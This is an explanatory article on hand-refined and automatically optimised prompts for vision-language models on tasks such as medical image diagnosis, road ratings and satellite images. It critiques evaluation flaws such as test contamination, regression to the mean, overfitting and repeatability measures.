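Some researchers refine the prompt on cases that they keep out of the test. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics*, two radiologists revised a prompt over ten rounds on brain MRI scans from five patients. They then fixed the wording and tested it on 100 scans from other patients. Fifty showed a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Another radiologist graded the answers.

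GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reported a lesion in all 50 scans with a metastasis, so their sensitivity was 100%. GPT-4o also reported a lesion in 46 of the 50 scans without a metastasis, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so in 48, so their specificity (the share of these scans they correctly cleared) was 8% and 4%. Their overall accuracy was 54% and 52%, compared with 50% for always reporting a metastasis.

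The test excluded the five patients, so an edit that happened to suit one of their scans could not raise the accuracy. The low accuracy is therefore a fair measure of how well the final prompt works on scans of this kind.

*A Reproducible Protocol and Framework* (2026) studied AI scoring of stained pathology slides in 80 cases. The researchers picked ten of those cases, told each model which of the ten it had misread, and asked it to improve the prompt. A score on all 80 cases would therefore include the ten used to revise the prompt. If the revisions corrected four errors among those ten, the score would rise by five percentage points even if the other 70 answers stayed the same.

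Five patients are still too few to reveal most faults in a prompt. A prompt that is wrong on 45% of scans has a 5% chance of getting five in a row right. If all five patients had metastases, a prompt that made the model report lesions on every scan would also have looked perfect. The researchers do not report how many had them.

They also give no scores for the earlier versions, so readers can't tell whether ten rounds made detection better or worse. They describe the aim as a clearer and more specific prompt. The reports were good in some respects. GPT-4o named the type of MRI image correctly in every case, and both models' lesion measurements were close to the radiologist's.

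The researchers suspect that the prompt's wording encouraged false alarms. The final prompt told the model to say whether any pathological findings were visible and, if so, to give their size and location. Every patient's history also mentioned a cancer, which made a metastasis a plausible guess even without the image. The concrete inspector's first prompt, "What kind of crack is this?", had a similar fault. The researchers call for tests of more neutral wording but did not run any.

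### The NEJM Image Challenge and its 12 errors

The NEJM Image Challenge is a weekly medical picture quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that pairs an image with a short case description and a multiple-choice question. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 of these cases in June 2025. Every prompt told the model to act as an experienced physician and professor, so the study can't show what the role contributed.

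| Model | Image and text | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 94% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 92% | 89% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 90% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 | 69% | 77% | 36.5% |

An attending physician scored 70.5% on the same cases, and three medical students scored between 38.5% and 47.5%.

The image-only score of o4-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is unusual because the other three models lost between 26 and 38 points without the text. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, a preprint on the same quiz, reports similar gains of 28 to 42 points when the researchers added the clinical text to the image. Zhou and colleagues warn that o4-mini-high may have been trained on some of the cases, because they circulate widely online. If so, its score of 94% is partly the result of memorization.

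Zhou and colleagues then examined the 12 cases that o4-mini-high got wrong when given both image and text. They attributed ten errors to faulty diagnostic reasoning and two to misreading the image or the text. They then tried two new prompts on them. The first, which told the model to work through five labelled stages from observation to conclusion, corrected six errors. The second, which gave the model three solved cases from the quiz with the official explanations, corrected seven.

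They conclude that refined prompting can fix some of the model's remaining errors. The results don't establish that, because a model that answers with some randomness will correct some of its errors on a second try even with the same prompt.

### What a second try corrects by itself

Suppose that o4-mini-high always gets 176 of the 200 cases right and is right half the time on the other 24. On a typical run it gets 12 of those 24 right, which makes 188 in total, or 94%. If the researchers ran the old prompt again on the 12 errors, the model would correct about six of them. If they also reran the 12 uncertain cases it got right the first time, it would get about six wrong, so its score on all 200 would still be about 188. Anyone who retested only the errors would see about six corrections but not the new errors that offset them.

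Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for an extreme result, such as the cases a model has just got wrong, tends to do better on the next measurement because bad luck was part of the reason for choosing it. For the 12 errors, the expected number of corrections from a plain rerun is:

expected corrections = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₂

where each p is the probability that the old prompt gets that case right on a new try. If the average p is 0.5, the sum is 6. If the model would give the same wrong answers every time, it is 0.

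Zhou and colleagues did not rerun the old prompt, so the value of p for their cases is unknown, but repeated tests of other models give some idea of it. *Performance of large language models* describes a text-only exam of 335 questions on radiation and cancer biology, which GPT-3.5 took five times. Between one attempt and the next, it corrected 20 to 25 of its roughly 130 errors, or 15% to 19%. On the second attempt it corrected 20 errors, but its score fell from 208 to 201, so it must have missed 27 questions that it had answered correctly the first time. A researcher who had changed the prompt between these two attempts and retested only the errors would have reported 20 corrections and missed the drop in score.

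Wrong answers also seem less stable than right ones. *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* reports ten tries at each text-only question. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 90% of the questions it got right, but on only 25% of those it got wrong. A changed answer can still be wrong, so these figures don't give p directly. In *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*, OpenAI's o1 took a quiz of clinical cases five times. It was right every time on 90.7% of the cases and at least once on 95.6%. So of the cases it missed at least once, it got just over half right on another try.

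At GPT-3.5's rate, a plain rerun would correct about two of the 12 errors, so six corrections would be hard to explain by luck. The new prompts may therefore have helped with some of these cases. But the benefit for a user depends on all 200 cases, and nobody ran the new prompts on the 188 that the model had got right. If the step-by-step prompt turned six of those into errors, or the solved examples turned seven, the gain would disappear, and either number is less than 4% of the 188. Such losses are common, as the test of lettered answer options on chart questions showed. With no losses, the new prompts would have scored 97% and 97.5%. Running the old and new prompts on all 200 cases would have shown whether the new ones improved accuracy overall.

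The three solved examples were also test cases. The quiz appears once a week, and the 200 test cases run from 5 August 2021 to 29 May 2025, a period of exactly 200 weekly issues. The examples date from 15, 22 and 29 May 2025. If one of them was among the 12 errors, the prompt contained its answer. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether this happened. If errors were spread evenly over the 200 cases, the chance that at least one example was among the 12 would be about 17%. It would be higher if the model did worse on recent cases, which are less likely to be in its training data.

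### Road surfaces, scored version by version

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Image-Based Large Language Model Approach to Road Pavement Monitoring*, published a score for every version of their prompt. The task was to rate photographs of roads on Ireland's official scale, which runs from 1 (failed) to 10 (no visible defects). They ran five versions ten times each on 42 images, spread almost evenly over the ten ratings. The table gives the mean error in points on the scale and the correlation, which measures how closely the model's ratings rise and fall with the official ones.

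| Version | Main change | Mean error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic question and a simple version of the rating standard | 2.17 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Role of a pavement engineer | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| 3 | Fuller description of the rating standard | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| 4 | Steps for inspecting the image | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| 5 | More detailed questions and steps | 1.07 | 0.85 |
| Three human experts | – | 1.10 | 0.86 |

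The largest drop came when Xu and colleagues added the expert role, which is the best evidence so far that such a role can help with specialist images. They describe the second version of the prompt as the first plus the role, although other wording may have changed too.

The correlation rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, so the first version already put the roads in nearly the right order. Its ratings must have been at the wrong level or on the wrong scale, because its mean error was not much better than the 2.5 points that would come from rating every road 5 if the roads were spread evenly across the scale. An assessor who rates every road two points too low, for example, has a perfect correlation and a mean error of 2. The role may therefore have corrected how harshly the model judged the roads, much as medical roles changed how readily text models recommended emergency care. A sentence such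 as "rate a road with a few fine cracks 6" might have done the same, but Xu and colleagues did not test that.

The steps in the fourth version were to ignore shadows and water stains, estimate how much of the surface each kind of defect covered, and then choose a rating. The fifth version added more detail and did no better on average. Xu and colleagues still preferred it, because the model rated too many roads 6 with the fourth version, while its ratings with the fifth were spread much like the experts'.

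Xu and colleagues refined their prompts to match reference ratings of 42 images, so those images are not an independent test. They then collected 82 new images from Google Street View and had three engineers rate them. Versions 3, 4 and 5 again had the smallest errors, and version 5 was off by 0.93 points on average. The reference for this test was the average rating of the two engineers who agreed most closely, and leaving out the third may have made it easier to match. Even so, the detailed prompts kept their advantage on new photographs, which few studies of hand-refined prompts have checked.

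### Criteria and examples on satellite images

*RSRCC* (2026), a benchmark about changes in satellite images, separates the effects of two additions to a prompt. Its researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, score small pieces of images from 1 to 5 on whether they showed an object such as a swimming pool, so that the pieces could be filtered. They tried four prompts on the same 100 image pairs, changing nothing else, and one person judged whether the scores were right.

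With only the basic instruction, which already gave the model an expert role, the evaluator agreed with 61% of the model's scores. Adding a guide to what the scores meant raised agreement to 74%, adding solved examples instead raised it to 87%, and adding both raised it to 98%. The combined gain of 37 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, 13 from the guide and 26 from the examples. Unlike the neuroradiology study, this one tested each part separately, so its results show that both helped and that the examples helped more.

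Some of the gain probably comes from telling the model how the evaluator assigns scores. Unless the prompt defines the scores, a model can't determine from the image whether the evaluator would give a blurred pool a 3 or a 4. Defining them makes the model's scores more useful without improving how it reads images. The result also rests on one evaluator, and the researchers do not mention hiding from that person which prompt had produced each score. They report no test of the four prompts on a second set of images.

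### How much the later rounds add

In the road study, the first revision improved the results most and the last did not improve them. The pattern was similar in a text-only study, *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* (2025), in which GPT-4 estimated from social media posts how likely an outbreak of conjunctivitis was. The researchers wrote three drafts before the final prompt, and later ran all four versions on the same 1,152 posts. The correlation with the reference answers was 0.71 for the first draft, 0.75 for the second and third, and 0.76 for the final prompt.

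Using new cases in each round avoids scoring a prompt on the cases that shaped it, but the new cases may be easier or harder than the old ones. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (2026), another text-only study, accuracy rose from 84.0% on 89 consent forms before refinement to 92.1% on 104 other forms at the end. Running the original prompt on the last 104 forms as well would have shown how much of the eight-point rise came from the revisions and how much, if any, came from easier forms.

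The conjunctivitis researchers also tested a change that no round of refinement had covered: they moved the post from the end of the final prompt to the beginning and left the rest as it was. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.63, a drop more than twice as large as the total gain from all the revisions.

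## How do automatic optimisers rewrite prompts for image tasks, and how much do they gain?

An automatic prompt optimiser is a program, usually driven by a language model, that repeatedly writes new prompts, scores them on labelled images and keeps the best. Optimised prompts usually score higher than the starting prompt on images not used in the search, but the gain depends heavily on how poor the starting prompt was. In a test of ten models on medical images, the best optimiser raised the average score on radiology questions from 41.8 to 45.6, and on classifying skin tone from 31.3 to 63.6.

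### Propose, score, select

Nearly all optimisers repeatedly propose candidate prompts, score each one on labelled images using a measure such as accuracy or F1, and select the ones to keep or revise.

A program can try many more prompts than the concrete inspector, who stopped after a dozen. According to the documentation for DSPy, an open-source Python library that contains several optimisers, a typical run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes, though long runs can cost tens of dollars. For about ten labelled examples, the documentation recommends a simple method that only adds solved examples to the prompt. For 50 or more, it recommends a random search, which tries many sets of solved examples and keeps the best-scoring set. For long runs of MIPROv2, one of the library's more elaborate optimisers, it suggests at least 200 examples to prevent overfitting. The inspector's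 50 photographs would be just enough for the random search, with none left for a test.

### How four optimisers propose new prompts

MIPROv2 searches over instructions and solved examples together. It builds on a method from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024). The optimiser first runs the current prompt on many inputs and saves the replies that score well as possible solved examples. A language model then drafts a range of instructions from the data and these replies. Finally, the optimiser tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches. It fits a statistical model to the results to predict which untried combinations are promising, a technique called Bayesian optimisation.

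SIMBA concentrates on cases that the model sometimes gets right. With the default settings in DSPy, it draws 32 development images and has the model answer each one six times. For each of the images whose scores varied most, it either adds a successful answer to the prompt as a solved example or has a language model write a rule, such as a feature to check before answering. It then scores up to seven new versions on the same 32 images. It runs this process eight times, then tests up to seven finalists on the whole development set. With 500 development images, this takes about 6,800 calls to the VLM. SIMBA picks the version with the highest score on the development set, without using separate validation images.

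*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changes only the instructions. It splits the labelled data into a feedback set and a validation set. A language model reads the task model's reasoning on a few feedback cases, together with the scores and any written comments, and revises the prompt. If the revision does better on those cases, GEPA scores it on the validation set. To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA finds those with the top score on at least one validation case and drops any that do no better than another prompt on any case and worse on at least one. It then draws from the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more cases. A prompt that handles corrosion cracks well can therefore survive even if its average is lower than that of a prompt that handles mould seams. On text-only tasks, Agrawal and colleagues report an aggregate gain of 13% for GEPA and 5.6% for MIPROv2.

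*TextGrad* (2024) borrows its terms from neural network training, where a gradient shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. TextGrad uses a language model's written criticism in place of the gradient. In three successive calls, a language model describes how the answer should change to score better, describes how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and rewrites the prompt accordingly.

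### Does written criticism work like a gradient?

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether criticism works like a gradient. It used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on text-only tasks, namely hard science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about who is lying. If the analogy held, an optimiser given wrong answers labelled as correct should have produced much worse prompts, but the paper found no significant loss. A single request for a better prompt also did about as well as the chain of three calls, except in one comparison on the logic puzzles.

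They think optimisers mostly find general instructions, such as to reason in steps or answer concisely, and seldom learn anything from a particular question. On the science questions and the arithmetic, a prompt that the model had improved without seeing any data beat the default prompt. This comparison takes little compute, but few studies of optimisers include it.

The claim that the gains come mostly from trying many prompts comes from the same study, and the evidence for it comes only from the logic puzzles. Melcer and colleagues compared an optimiser that accepted every rewrite with one that replaced the current prompt only if the best new candidate did better on 50 validation questions. This check helped significantly when the optimiser wrote five candidates per round, but not when it wrote one and the check could only block bad rewrites (P = 0.44). The benefit therefore seems to have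 come from having more chances to find a good prompt. But in a longer experiment, 100 rounds of rewriting brought little improvement after the first few, although each round was also a chance to find a better prompt. Melcer and colleagues ask for more research before anyone generalises the result.

They also traced how one very successful puzzle prompt came to include the false claim that the puzzles always have definite answers. The model had been answering "unknown" too often, so the false claim raised its accuracy. An optimiser working on the inspector's photographs could similarly write that a rust stain always means a corrosion crack, which would raise the score on a set of photographs where that happened to be true.

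### Showing the optimiser the failed images

Most optimisers were designed for text. Applied to an image task, they read the question, the model's wrong answer and the right one, but not the picture. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that such an optimiser can tell that the model failed but not why. Their method, Cross-Modal Visual Feedback (CMVF), lets a second VLM look at the failed images. Each round has five steps:

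1. The target model, which is the VLM that will eventually use the prompt, answers the questions about the 150 development images. The program collects the wrong answers.
2. For each failure, the second VLM (Qwen3.5-9B) receives only the image and the question, and describes what in the picture is relevant. It sees neither the target model's answer nor the correct one, so it can't make up an explanation to fit them.
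3. The second VLM then receives up to 30 failures, each with its description, the wrong answer and the right answer, and summarises the blind spots that recur.
4. It rewrites the prompt so that the target model checks for those features before answering.
5. The program scores the prompt on 150 validation images and saves it if it is the best so far.

After 20 rounds, the optimiser returns the prompt that scored best on the validation images. The prompt is ordinary text, so the second VLM is no longer needed and processing each new image takes no more compute than before. An optimisation run took 2.6 hours on the smallest target model, compared with 2.1 hours for TextGrad.

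The resulting prompts read like checklists. For questions about charts, the instructions were to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values. For questions about text in photographs, they were to scan the whole image for small text. TextGrad's prompt for the same photographs told the model to ignore text it could not verify by sight, which is nearly the opposite of what the task requires. OPRO, an older optimiser, produced a prompt that told the model to imagine its mind as a still pond. That prompt scored 69.1% on the photographs, compared with 63.8% for TextGrad's and 71.5% for CMVF's, so a prompt that makes sense to a reader does not always score higher.

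### How much the images added

Liu and colleagues compared CMVF with five optimisers that don't use the images. Their tests covered 12 datasets and four target models, but they ran only eight of the datasets on all four models. The table gives average accuracy on those eight, over three runs.

| Target model | Best rival | Rival's accuracy | CMVF's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | DSPy | 72.0% | 75.0% |
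| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TextGrad | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | ProTeGi | 55.6% | 58.7% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | DSPy | 53.8% | 55.9% |

CMVF's average gain over the best rival was 2.4 points. Its largest gain on a single dataset was 6.5 points, on everyday photographs with Qwen3.5-4B. CMVF had the highest score in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and lost to a rival in seven. With Phi-3.5-vision on the everyday photographs, it trailed DSPy by almost six points. On the other four datasets, which Liu and colleagues ran only on Qwen3.5-4B, CMVF led by 3.3 points on average.

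Every method started from the same prompt, but Liu and colleagues report no test score for it, so their results show which optimiser did best but not how much any of them improved on the original prompt, or whether some made it worse. OPRO may have made it worse on the chart questions with Qwen3.5-4B, where it averaged 25.1% while the other methods scored between 75% and 82%. Its three runs varied so widely that at least one must have scored below 10%.

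Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the optimiser's access to the images. Their own comparison on Qwen3.5-4B gives a more mixed picture:

| Feedback given to the optimiser | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| TextGrad, text only | 70.3% |
| Longer feedback, still without images | 71.9% |
| General captions of the images | 72.2% |
| Descriptions related to the question, not grouped | 72.8% |
| Full CMVF, with errors grouped into blind spots | 75.0% |

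Letting the optimiser look at the images added only 0.9 points to the longer text-only feedback. Most of the advantage appeared when it also grouped the failures and compared the descriptions with the right answers. The way it grouped them mattered too, since two variants, one with a memory of earlier rounds and one that split the errors up before summarising them, scored 72.1% and 72.2%, about the same as DSPy.

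Liu and colleagues tested whether the prompts were specific to one model by using those optimised for the three other models, unchanged, on Qwen3.5-4B. These prompts averaged 71.5%, 72.1% and 73.1%, compared with 75.0% for the prompts optimised on Qwen3.5-4B itself. Liu and colleagues emphasise that all three beat TextGrad's 70.3%, but only one was clearly ahead of DSPy, the strongest rival on that model, which scored 72.0%. The test suggests that the checklists contain advice other models can use, but that a user who changes models should expect to lose a few points.

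### Putting pictures in the prompt

The difference between two kinds of bird can be easier to show in a picture than to describe in words. In *Multimodal Prompt Optimization*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts that contain a reference image as well as text. A language model analyses the current prompt's failures, rewrites the text and writes instructions for an image generator, which makes a new picture, edits the existing one or blends several. In each round, the optimiser keeps the three best prompts and makes nine new ones from them.

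Scoring nine candidates per round takes many trials, so Choi and colleagues use earlier scores to predict which new prompts will do well. The correlation between a prompt's score and the average score of the prompts derived from it was 0.88. Each new prompt starts with an estimate based on the score of its parent, the prompt it was derived from, and this estimate counts as ten imaginary trials. If the parent was right 70% of the time, the new prompt starts as though it had been right seven times and wrong three. The program then uses most of its trials on the candidates that look promising. This matched the result of testing every candidate equally, but with 70% fewer trials.

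Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also scored a plain handwritten prompt. Across ten tasks with images, videos and molecules, average accuracy was 44.1% with the handwritten prompt, 60.0% with the best text-only optimiser and 65.1% with theirs. The gains varied greatly between tasks. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the target model, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.4% on diseased leaves and from 47.9% to 78.6% on bird species, but only from 35.2% to 38.2% on radiology questions. A reference picture is most useful when one picture can show how the classes differ, and a radiology question may be about any organ or finding.

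The leaf task also shows that text and picture depend on each other. The optimised picture scored 50.4% with the handwritten text, and the optimised text scored 55.6% without the picture. The second score understates what text can do by itself, because the optimised text refers to the picture. The best text-only optimiser reached 69.0% on the leaves, so by that comparison the picture adds about seven points. It also adds computation to every query, because the model has to process it each time.

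### When the failures don't fit

An image takes up hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a language model analysing failed examples can read only some of the failures at once. *UniAPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by grouping similar errors and writing feedback on each group. It also stores past feedback and prompts. In each round, it retrieves old feedback that resembles the new, merges the two, and discards any advice that fails to correct errors when the model follows it.

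The tests included only one set of still images, a collection of memes to classify. On its 698 test items, the F1 score rose from 25.8 with a simple prompt to 37.6, while the best competing method reached 28.6. The other tests used text or the company's own videos, and the test sets for extracting keywords from videos held only 22 to 45 items.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately started from minimal prompts, which can make the gains from optimisation look larger. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B was asked to detect videos with little motion, its F1 score was 0 with the minimal prompt, meaning it correctly identified none of them, and 83.1 with the optimised prompt. But telling the model to reason step by step raised the score to 54.5, so much of the gain was available without an optimiser.

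### Refining the description of a pathology slide

In *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), the VLM first describes a microscope image of tissue, following a description prompt. It then receives the image again with its own description and chooses a diagnosis. The optimiser changes only the description prompt, not the question.

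The search has two phases. In the first, the program selects prompts for the number and novelty of their medical terms, regardless of accuracy, so that it explores many ways of describing tissue. In the second, it selects them for accuracy on the labelled development images (only 30 per class for breast tissue). There were no separate validation images, but the final scores come from about 80 other images per class.

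| Task and model | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or invasive cancer, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9% | 91.3% |
| Normal or invasive cancer, GPT-4o | 52.3% | 80.3% |
| Cancer confined to the ducts or invasive, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Cancer confined to the ducts or invasive, GPT-4o | 59.5% | 89.5% |

Hong and colleagues also compared the optimised prompt with definitions that people had compiled from clinical knowledge. The definitions gave Gemini 86.0% on the first task, so the optimiser's advantage over careful human work was about five points, not 19. Another automatic method, which does not refine descriptions, reached 88.0%. The difference between that and the optimised prompt's 91.3% is roughly five images on a test set of about 160. The paper's confidence intervals reflect variation between optimisation runs, but not the uncertainty from having so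 few test images.

Some of the improvement came from correcting a bias. Gemini called too many normal samples cancer with the starting prompt, and its errors were more balanced with the optimised one. Selecting for medical vocabulary did not itself make the diagnoses more accurate, since a search for accuracy alone led to about the same accuracy. That search did produce less detailed and less structured descriptions.

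The transfer test is easier to interpret than the one for CMVF because it includes scores for the starting prompt. Gemini scored 71.9% with the starting prompt, 86.8% with the prompt GPT-4o had optimised for itself, and 91.3% with its own optimised prompt. GPT-4o scored 52.3% with the starting prompt, 71.0% with Gemini's optimised prompt, and 80.3% with its own. The transferred prompts therefore produced about two thirds to three quarters of the gain each model got from its own prompt.

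### Ten models on five medical tasks

*Prompt Triage* (Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison on medical images. It tested ten open models, from 3 to 90 billion parameters, on five tasks: answering radiology questions, classifying endoscopy images, classifying chest X-rays, identifying skin tone, and diagnosing skin lesions. The plain prompts came from an earlier study and already included an instruction to reason in steps. Four optimisers (random search, MIPROv2, SIMBA and GEPA) each used 500 development images per task, in three runs with different images. The held-out test sets ranged from 104 to 1,586 images.

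Singhvi and colleagues report a median relative improvement of 53%. The median case is the smallest Qwen model on the radiology questions, whose score rose from 29.5 to 45.1, a gain of 15.6 points or 53% of its starting score. Relative gains can be very large when the starting score is close to zero. MedGemma's rise on skin tone from 1.9 to 65.7 is a gain of 3,358%, while the largest Qwen model's rise from 69.2 to 89.1 is a gain of only 29%, although the Qwen model ended up more accurate.

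The absolute scores, averaged over the ten models, are easier to compare. The printed averages match the individual models' scores for the plain prompt but not for the optimisers, so the table also gives averages recalculated from the individual scores. The first and fourth tasks are scored on exact or nearly exact answers, the second and third on F1, and the last on top-3 accuracy.

| Task | Plain prompt | Best optimiser, as printed | Best optimiser, recalculated |
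|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology questions | 41.8 | 45.6 (SIMBA) | 46.9 (SIMBA) |
| Endoscopy images | 16.8 | 22.8 (SIMBA) | 24.3 (SIMBA) |
| Chest X-rays | 18.2 | 22.7 (SIMBA) | 21.6 (SIMBA) |
| Skin tone | 31.3 | 63.6 (GEPA) | 73.5 (SIMBA) |
| Skin diagnosis | 12.9 | 24.2 (SIMBA) | 27.4 (SIMBA) |

On four of the five tasks, the average score stayed below 50 even with the best optimiser. Gains were about 3 to 15 points on every task except skin tone.

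The skin-tone gains are the largest and the hardest to interpret. The models had to choose one of three groups, so random guessing would score about 33, but five of the ten models scored between 0 and 16 with the plain prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got none of the 104 images right with the plain prompt, random search or GEPA, but scored 83.2 with SIMBA. A model that merely had trouble judging skin tone would be right some of the time, so these models more likely answered in a form that the exact-match scorer rejected, for example by naming a single skin type when the scorer wanted the code "34" for types III and IV. Singhvi and colleagues don't report how many answers were unreadable. They describe MedGemma as rising from nearly random to clinically meaningful, but its starting score of 1.9 is two correct images out of 104, far below what guessing would score.

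Format repair probably doesn't account for the whole gain. The five models that started above 33 averaged 54.4 with the plain prompt and 79.1 with SIMBA. Some of that gain could be due to format, but the optimised prompts also define the skin types, which gives the models useful information.

### Picking the best of four

The 53% has another weakness. For each model and task, Singhvi and colleagues took whichever optimiser scored highest on the test images, but a user has to choose one before seeing any test scores. The paper's results for individual models can be used to calculate what each optimiser would have gained if used for all 50 combinations of model and task.

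| Optimiser | Median change | Combinations in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| SIMBA | +12 points | 8 of 50 |
| GEPA | +8 points | 6 of 50 |
| MIPROv2 | +5 points | 11 of 50 |
| Random search | +4 points | 14 of 50 |
| Best of the four on the test images | +12 points | 5 of 50 |

Always using SIMBA would have given nearly the same median gain as picking the best optimiser for each combination. But nobody knew beforehand that SIMBA would do best, and the published text results, in which GEPA beat MIPROv2, did not include it. Always using random search would have given a third as much gain and made the prompt worse in more than a quarter of the combinations.

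In five combinations, the plain prompt beat all four optimisers. Three of the five used MedGemma, the only one of the ten models trained specifically for medicine.

| Model and task | Plain prompt | Best optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, radiology questions | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| MedGemma, endoscopy images | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| MedGemma, chest X-rays | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, endoscopy images | 24.3 | 22.0 |
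| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, chest X-rays | 24.8 | 22.2 |

Singhvi and colleagues mention only one such case in their text, Llama 3.2 11B on chest X-rays, but their table shows GEPA ahead of the plain prompt there, at 21.9 to 21.0. The highest score of any model on the chest X-rays was MedGemma's 37.5, with the plain prompt.

SIMBA and random search both include the plain prompt among their candidates, so they replace it only if another prompt does at least as well on the development images. When the replacement does worse on the test images, the search has overfitted to the development images. MedGemma may be more prone to this because its training had already taught it the conventions of medical questions, which left the optimisers less to add.

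### What the optimised prompts contain

Singhvi and colleagues print several of the winning prompts, which mix useful instructions with text left over from the search. GEPA's prompt for skin tone is among the most sensible. It describes all six skin types, explains that "12", "34" and "56" each stand for two neighbouring types, and lists features to check, such as undertones and freckles.

The highest-scoring prompt on radiology questions, which MIPROv2 wrote for the largest Qwen model, instructs the model to decide whether the boundary between grey and white matter has changed on a brain MRI. That instruction evidently comes from a single development question, but the model receives it with every question, including those about the chest. The prompt scored 59.1, against 58.8 for the plain prompt. One of SIMBA's prompts for chest X-rays contains the same paragraph twice, and the paragraph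 discusses what went wrong "in this case", referring to an image that the model using the prompt is not given.

SIMBA's prompt for skin diagnosis raised the score of Llama 3.2 90B from 16.3 to 33.0. Most of the published prompt is advice on choosing a skin-tone group, a different task. The part about diagnosis tells the model to include benign conditions such as seborrhoeic keratosis in its top three diagnoses for small, dark, round lesions, along with more worrying ones such as melanoma. This could raise the score simply because benign lesions are common in the dataset. In a clinic that sees mostly suspicious lesions, the same instruction could push a cancer out of the top three.

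Optimised prompts are plain text, so a specialist can check them for such lines before use. If a line is deleted, the edited prompt's score is unknown until someone tests it on labelled images.

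## Does a refined prompt give more reliable answers?

A refined prompt can make a VLM's answers more repeatable, but a prompt that improves accuracy can also make them less repeatable. On dental X-rays, a prompt that raised accuracy on one question from 17.5% to 77.5% lowered the share of images that got the same answer twice from 92.5% to 52.5%. A new prompt can also give wrong answers on cases that the old one got right, and the average score doesn't show those losses.

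### Same prompt, new wording, new model

An answer can be reliable in three senses. It is repeatable if the model gives it again for the same image and prompt. It is robust to wording if it stays the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. It is stable across updates if it stays the same when the provider replaces one model version with another.

In the text-only study *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated*, GPT-5.2 gave about 4.6% of files in biomedical repositories a different label when it labelled them again. Changing the prompting strategy changed 8% to 9% of the labels, and switching to a smaller GPT model changed 11% to 14%. Switching to a smaller model differs from updating one, so the last figure is only a rough guide to what an update might do.

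Direct evidence on model updates also comes from text tasks. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, cite a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner of models that detect toxic comments. Across updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some correct predictions still became wrong. The transfer tests of automatic optimisers showed that prompts tuned for one model also tend to lose a few points on another.

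Users may not notice an update. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and its programming interface returns a "system fingerprint" that helps users track these changes. The ChatGPT website does not provide this information.

### Agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of repeatability is agreement, the share of images that get the same answer in two runs. It can be high for a bad reason. If a model answers "crack" for nearly every photograph, two runs will mostly agree even if the few exceptions fall at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

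kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is what two runs would reach if each kept its overall share of "crack" and "no crack" answers but assigned them to photographs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose the concrete inspector runs two prompts twice each on the 50 photographs:

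| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "Crack" both times | 25 | 40 |
| "Crack", then "no crack" | 5 | 5 |
| "No crack", then "crack" | 5 | 5 |
| "No crack" both times | 15 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | −0.11 |

With prompt A, each run answers "crack" for 30 of the 50 photographs, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58. With prompt B, each run answers "crack" for 45 photographs. Agreement is still 0.80, but no photograph is classified as sound in both runs.

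This happens with real images. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*, researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether dental X-rays showed pulp stones, which are small calcified lumps inside teeth. On average, 90.9% of the answers for an image matched the most common one, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two runs, was only 0.26. Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one answer dominates. The inspector should report plain agreement alongside kappa and check how often the model gives each answer.

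None of these measures shows whether the answers are right.

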